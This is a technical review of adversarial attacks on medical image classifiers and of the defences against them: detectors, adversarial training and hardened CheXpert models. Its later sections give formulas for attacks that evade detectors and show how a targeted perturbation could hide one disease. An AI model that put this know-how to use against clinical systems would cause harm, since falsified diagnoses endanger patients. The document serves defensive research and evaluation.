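Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, first measured how easily undefended classifiers fail. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ChestX-ray14 images with two classes (no finding and pneumothorax), three classes (adding mass) and four classes (adding nodule). All attacks were white-box and untargeted. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3/255.

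| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| FGSM | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| BIM | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The last three attacks reduced all three classifiers to 0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255. At that budget, PGD also reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and 0.4% on skin lesions.

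A budget of 0.3/255 allows each pixel to change by at most 0.3 of a grey level, so saving the X-ray as an 8-bit file would erase the perturbation.

The two-class classifier was also weak before the attack, with an AUROC of only 0.61 despite an accuracy of 94%. If the classes had been the same size, that accuracy would have guaranteed an AUROC of at least 0.88, so one class must have dominated the test set and the classifier must have done poorly on the smaller one.

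Ma and colleagues conclude that more classes make a classifier more vulnerable. That fits untargeted attacks, because each extra class adds another wrong answer that counts as success, but an extra class doesn't help an attacker who specifically wants "no finding". The classifiers with more classes also made more mistakes before any attack.

They also conclude that medical classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs, which often need a budget above 8/255. But that figure comes from targeted attacks, and their own attacks were untargeted. In Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks on photographs, the largest pixel change averaged 0.004, which is also about one grey level. The type of attack could therefore explain much of the gap.

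Ma and colleagues give two reasons for the vulnerability they found. Some medical images have texture over large areas, which gives the attacker more sensitive pixels to change. More importantly, they argue, networks designed for photographs are too large for simple medical tasks. When they moved example images in two adversarial directions, the loss rose steeply for medical images and stayed nearly flat for photographs. They did not test a smaller network, which would have checked the second reason directly.

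Rodriguez and colleagues' shallow network, which resisted attacks better than deeper ones, fits this argument. A benchmark in the survey by Dong and colleagues complicates it. After ordinary training, both a large network (Wide-ResNet) and a small one (MobileNetV2) had 0% accuracy on retinal photographs under PGD at 8/255. After adversarial training, the large network's accuracy under attack was 45.7% and the small one's was 28.3%. A large network may therefore be easy to fool after ordinary training but become more resistant than a small one after adversarial training.

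### Detectors that read a network's internal features

Ma and colleagues then trained detectors to separate clean images from adversarial ones. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before classifying it. The simplest detector feeds the features from the second-to-last layer to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Another version first rounds the features to a few levels.

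The kernel density detector checks whether an image's features lie close to those of training images from the class the network predicts. If $h(x)$ stands for the features and $X_k$ for the training images of class *k*, the density is

$$\text{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A low density means that the image resembles few clean members of its supposed class.

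The fourth detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which depends on the distances $r_1,\dots,r_n$ to the image's *n* nearest neighbours:

$$\text{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The value is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away, as they tend to be for an image outside the usual clusters. This detector computes the value at every layer of the network.

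The next table gives each detector's AUROC on the two-class chest X-rays. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives an adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a clean one.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kernel density | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rounded features | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
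| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The deep-feature detector's score also stayed above 0.98 on retinal photographs and skin lesions. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks.

A detector trained only on FGSM or only on PGD also recognised the other attacks, with an AUROC of 1.00 in every case. But this second experiment used the same X-rays for training and testing and changed only the attack, so the detector had already seen the clean versions. The result doesn't show how well it would work on new patients.

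A high AUROC does not show that a detector would be useful in a hospital, where false alarms must be rare. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.98 and still catch no attacks unless it also flags at least 2% of clean images.

### Why detection was easy

Ma and colleagues attribute the easy detection of adversarial medical images to the network's features. When they plotted these features in two dimensions, clean and adversarial images formed almost separate groups. Clean medical images activated only a small part of the network's feature maps, so even slight distortions elsewhere stood out. Photographs activated large areas, which hid similar distortions.

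Maps of the regions that most influenced the network's answer showed a similar difference. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the most influential region from the ear to the face, so it stayed on the cat. In medical images, the attack moved it from the diseased area to places irrelevant to the diagnosis. The maps cover only a few images, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

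The attacks may also be easy to detect because of their design. FGSM, BIM and PGD keep raising the loss after the prediction has changed, which can push the features far beyond those of any real X-ray. Attacks that stop at the decision boundary might leave fainter traces. The Carlini–Wagner attack can stop early, and the detectors caught it just as well, but the paper does not give the margin the attack had to reach.

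### An attacker who knows about the detector

None of these attacks tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the detector can add its suspicion score $D(x')$ to the loss:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(x',y)-\lambda D(x')\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & \min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(x',t)+\lambda D(x')
\end{aligned}$$

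The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the detector. PGD can solve both problems if the detector has a gradient, as the kernel density does.

A random forest has no useful gradient, but the attacker can get around that by copying the features of a real image. To turn a pneumothorax into "no finding", the attacker picks another patient's healthy X-ray $x_t$ and solves

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \lVert h(x')-h(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

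If the altered image's features exactly match those of the healthy X-ray, the rest of the network outputs "no finding" and the detector does not flag the image, because both receive the same numbers as for the healthy X-ray. This method suits targeted attacks, since the attacker already knows which class to imitate. Whether a small perturbation can match the features closely enough has to be tested experimentally.

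Ma and colleagues anticipated attacks that evade detectors, suggesting that an attacker might exploit the diseased regions of an image to produce features that look normal. In 2021, Yao and colleagues published the hierarchical feature constraint, an attack that hides adversarial features from detectors. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* reports that the attack was effective in tests on X-rays and retinal photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG16. Its summary of the tests gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that detectors can be evaded but does not show how often.

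When a detector guards the classifier, an attack has to fool both. If the detector flags images with a score of τ or more, the success rates become

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:}\quad & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_i)\neq y_i \text{ and } D(x'_i)<\tau\big]\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x'_i)=t \text{ and } D(x'_i)<\tau\big]
\end{aligned}$$

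Suppose ordinary PGD changes the classifier's answer on 99 of 100 X-rays, but the detector flags 97 of the 100. At most 3 attacks succeed, meaning they change the answer without being flagged. An adapted attack might change only 80 answers and trigger 20 flags, so between 60 and 80 attacks succeed. Measured only by changed answers, the adapted attack looks weaker (80% against 99%), but it succeeds at least 20 times as often against the classifier and detector together.

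This definition fits fraud better than sabotage. A clinic that wants a false diagnosis fails if the system sends the image to a radiologist, but someone who wants to disrupt the hospital might be satisfied with triggering so many alarms that staff switch the detector off.

### Detecting attacks on lung CT

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. The CT task was again to separate malignant from benign nodules with a VGG16 classifier. Two detectors were neural networks that examined the image itself, and the other three applied simpler methods to features from a DenseNet-121. The researchers trained all five on clean images and BIM examples.

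The table gives detection accuracy on CT, where half of the test images were adversarial and guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | BIM, 0.004 | BIM, 0.008 | PGD, 0.004 | PGD, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 96.2% |
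| Random forest | 81.2% | 89.1% | 90.6% | 95.8% |

Larger perturbations fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect, and the detectors did poorly at very small budgets. Joel and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less because weak attacks change fewer of the classifier's answers. That is true on average, but their earlier nodule study found that a fifth of the CT images changed class at budgets below 0.0003. An attacker who only needs to change the classification of borderline nodules could choose those images and stay well below the budgets in the table, provided that storing the image doesn't remove the perturbation.

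Training the detector on smaller perturbations helped it recognise small attacks, but when the training perturbations became too small, it could no longer learn to distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

The random forest did worse in Joel and colleagues' study than in Ma and colleagues' study, especially on mammograms, where it recognised only 67.1% of images correctly under PGD at 0.004. This may be because Ma and colleagues took the features from the network under attack, where the perturbation does the most damage, while Joel and colleagues took them from a different network. The studies also used different images and measures, so this is a guess.

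Neither study adapted its attack to evade the detector, and both tested detection only on two-class tasks, where targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. Joel and colleagues also cite work by Shi and colleagues in which detectors were much better than human specialists at recognising adversarial chest X-rays and retinal photographs, which suggests that software could catch some attacks that clinicians miss.

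### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of guarding it. In each round, the developer attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights θ to give the right answer on the attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is an ordinary untargeted attack, usually PGD. Ten PGD steps add ten backpropagation passes to every batch of images, so training takes many times longer.

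For a small budget, the inner maximum is roughly

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x J(x,y)\rVert_1$$

Adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, because a large sum lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large effect. The penalty can also stop the network from using faint patterns that help it recognise disease, so accuracy on clean images often falls. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, it fell from 71.3% to 58.8% on a two-class retinal task and from 60.0% to 52.0% on a three-class skin task.

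Joel and colleagues compared adversarial training with detection on an equal mix of clean images and BIM examples.

| Images | No defence | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

The undefended accuracy figures on the mix are all close to 50%, however good the classifier was, because the attack reversed nearly every answer.

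The two defences' scores are not directly comparable. The detector's score excludes the adversarial images it catches and counts wrongly rejected clean images as errors, so even a perfect detector could only restore the clean accuracy, which was 75.4% on CT. The adversarially trained classifier had to diagnose every image, but the attacks on it may have been easier to resist because the study appears to have reused examples built on the original classifier. Such a test measures resistance to transferred attacks, not to an attacker who has the new weights.

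### Hardened classifiers on CheXpert

Rao and colleagues trained a six-output DenseNet-121 on a mixture of clean CheXpert images and PGD examples with a budget of 4/255, then rebuilt their attacks directly against the new network. They also attacked it with examples generated on undefended networks. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six outputs.

| Attack | Built on the hardened network | Built on an ordinary DenseNet-121 | Built on a ResNet-50 |
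|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| PGD | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Momentum | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.804 |
| Diverse inputs | 0.808 | 0.846 | 0.836 |
| Distributionally adversarial | 0.836 | 0.865 | 0.859 |

AUROC on clean images was 0.876, compared with 0.878 for ordinary training, so hardening cost almost nothing here.

The classifier may be less robust than the table implies, because FGSM did more damage with examples built on another network than with examples built from the hardened network's own gradients. An attacker with the weights could also use the transferred examples, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage as they did. The hardened network's gradients may therefore be a poor guide for a single large step, and a more thorough search than PGD might lower AUROC further. On CT, AutoAttack caused far more errors than PGD in one of Xiang and colleagues'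 hardened classifiers.

AUROC fell sharply as perturbations grew larger than those used in training. For perturbations above about 0.03 (8 grey levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), Rao and colleagues got better results by combining adversarial training with pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image to try to destroy the perturbation.

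Pixel deflection alone lowered clean AUROC from 0.878 to 0.703, a much larger drop than adversarial training caused. Under attack, it kept AUROC at about 0.69 on the same network. But all the attacks on pixel deflection, including those on the combined defence, used examples built on an ordinary DenseNet-121. The attacker didn't have the hardened weights or know about the deflection step, whereas adversarial training alone faced attacks built on the hardened network itself. The comparison therefore favours the combined defence, and its steady AUROC at large attack budgets does not show that it would withstand an attack adapted to it.

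### A benchmark where hardening failed

Dong and colleagues reported less favourable results for adversarial training in their benchmark. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 8,000 images from ChestX-ray14 and attacked each network with 20 steps of untargeted PGD, using its own gradients.

| Budget of the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
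| No attack | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| 2/255 | 0.157 | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the hardened classifiers ranked images barely better than chance, and at 8/255 they did worse than chance, even after training at that budget. AUROC on clean images rose slightly, which Dong and colleagues attribute to small perturbations adding variety to the training images.

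Rao and colleagues' AUROC of about 0.81 at 4/255 may be largely due to the size of their dataset, CheXpert, which is about 28 times as large as the benchmark's training set. But the studies also differ in network, diseases and clean performance, so it is not certain that the amount of data explains the gap.

The benchmark also tested multi-perturbation training, which Xu and colleagues designed for medical classifiers. This method varies the attack's budget and number of steps during training. It did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training at every budget.

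Dong and colleagues extended the test to a CLIP-type vision-language model. They hardened it on the MIMIC collection in three ways and attacked it on collections it had not been trained on. With the best of the three methods, PGD lowered AUROC from 0.866 to 0.694 on CheXpert, from 0.702 to 0.541 on ChestX-ray14 and from 0.627 to 0.505 on PadChest. They conclude that the robustness generalises effectively to new collections, but on PadChest the attacked model was no better than chance. The comparison also lacks an unhardened model, so it doesn't show how much the hardening helped.

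The benchmark includes no targeted attacks on chest X-rays and no CT tasks. In more recent work, adversarial training helped only a little against the 2026 diffusion attack. Retraining sometimes lowered the fooling rate of universal perturbations without protecting patients with pneumonia.

### Separate paths for clean and attacked images

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) tried to keep adversarial training from reducing accuracy on clean images. The network's batch normalisation layers rescale the values passing through it to a standard range. Clean and adversarial images produce different ranges, so a single set of scaling values is a compromise between them. Han and colleagues gave the network two sets, one for each kind of image, while both kinds shared all the other weights.

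Han and colleagues tested adversarial training with two sets of scaling values on CheXpert, lung CT patches and knee MRI slices. Standard adversarial training clearly lowered AUROC on the CT and MRI tasks, which had only a few thousand images each, and lowered it less on CheXpert, which had 191,027 X-rays. The version with two sets of scaling values showed no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three.

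The lack of a significant difference on CheXpert is weak evidence, because the test set had only 202 X-rays and the researchers required a p-value below 0.001. A second test on 22,433 X-rays from another hospital system is more informative. In that test, the network performed nearly as well overall as an ordinarily trained one, but slightly worse on three findings, including cardiomegaly and edema.

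The main article shows attack results only for chest X-rays. An untargeted PGD attack did limited damage to a hardened network trained with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels, but the article doesn't say which set of scaling values that network used. The choice matters because always using the set for clean images may lose the protection, while always using the set for adversarial images gives up the high accuracy. A hospital doesn't know which kind of image it has received, so choosing the right set for each image would require a detector, which an attacker could also try to fool.

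### Could an attacker still hide one disease?

A single-label classifier that resists every untargeted attack within a budget also resists every targeted attack within that budget, because reaching a chosen wrong class is itself an error. The results on multi-label classifiers do not show the same resistance to targeted attacks. Rao and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all measured the AUROC of hardened chest X-ray classifiers under attacks that pushed every label away from the truth at once. An attacker who wants to hide one disease can use the whole budget on that disease.

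The earlier linear classifier for effusion and cardiomegaly shows how large the difference can be. For each disease, its absolute weights total 100, and 80 of that is on pixels where the two diseases' weights have the same sign. Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion but a normal heart. An untargeted attack tries to lower the effusion score and raise the cardiomegaly score. If both labels have equal weight in the loss, these aims cancel out wherever the signs agree, so the attack changes only the remaining pixels and lowers the effusion score by 20 times epsilon.

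A targeted attack on the effusion alone moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the effusion score, which falls by 100 times epsilon, five times as far. The cardiomegaly score also falls, but the heart was normal, so the classifier still gets it right. The attacker hides the effusion without adding a false finding that might raise suspicion.
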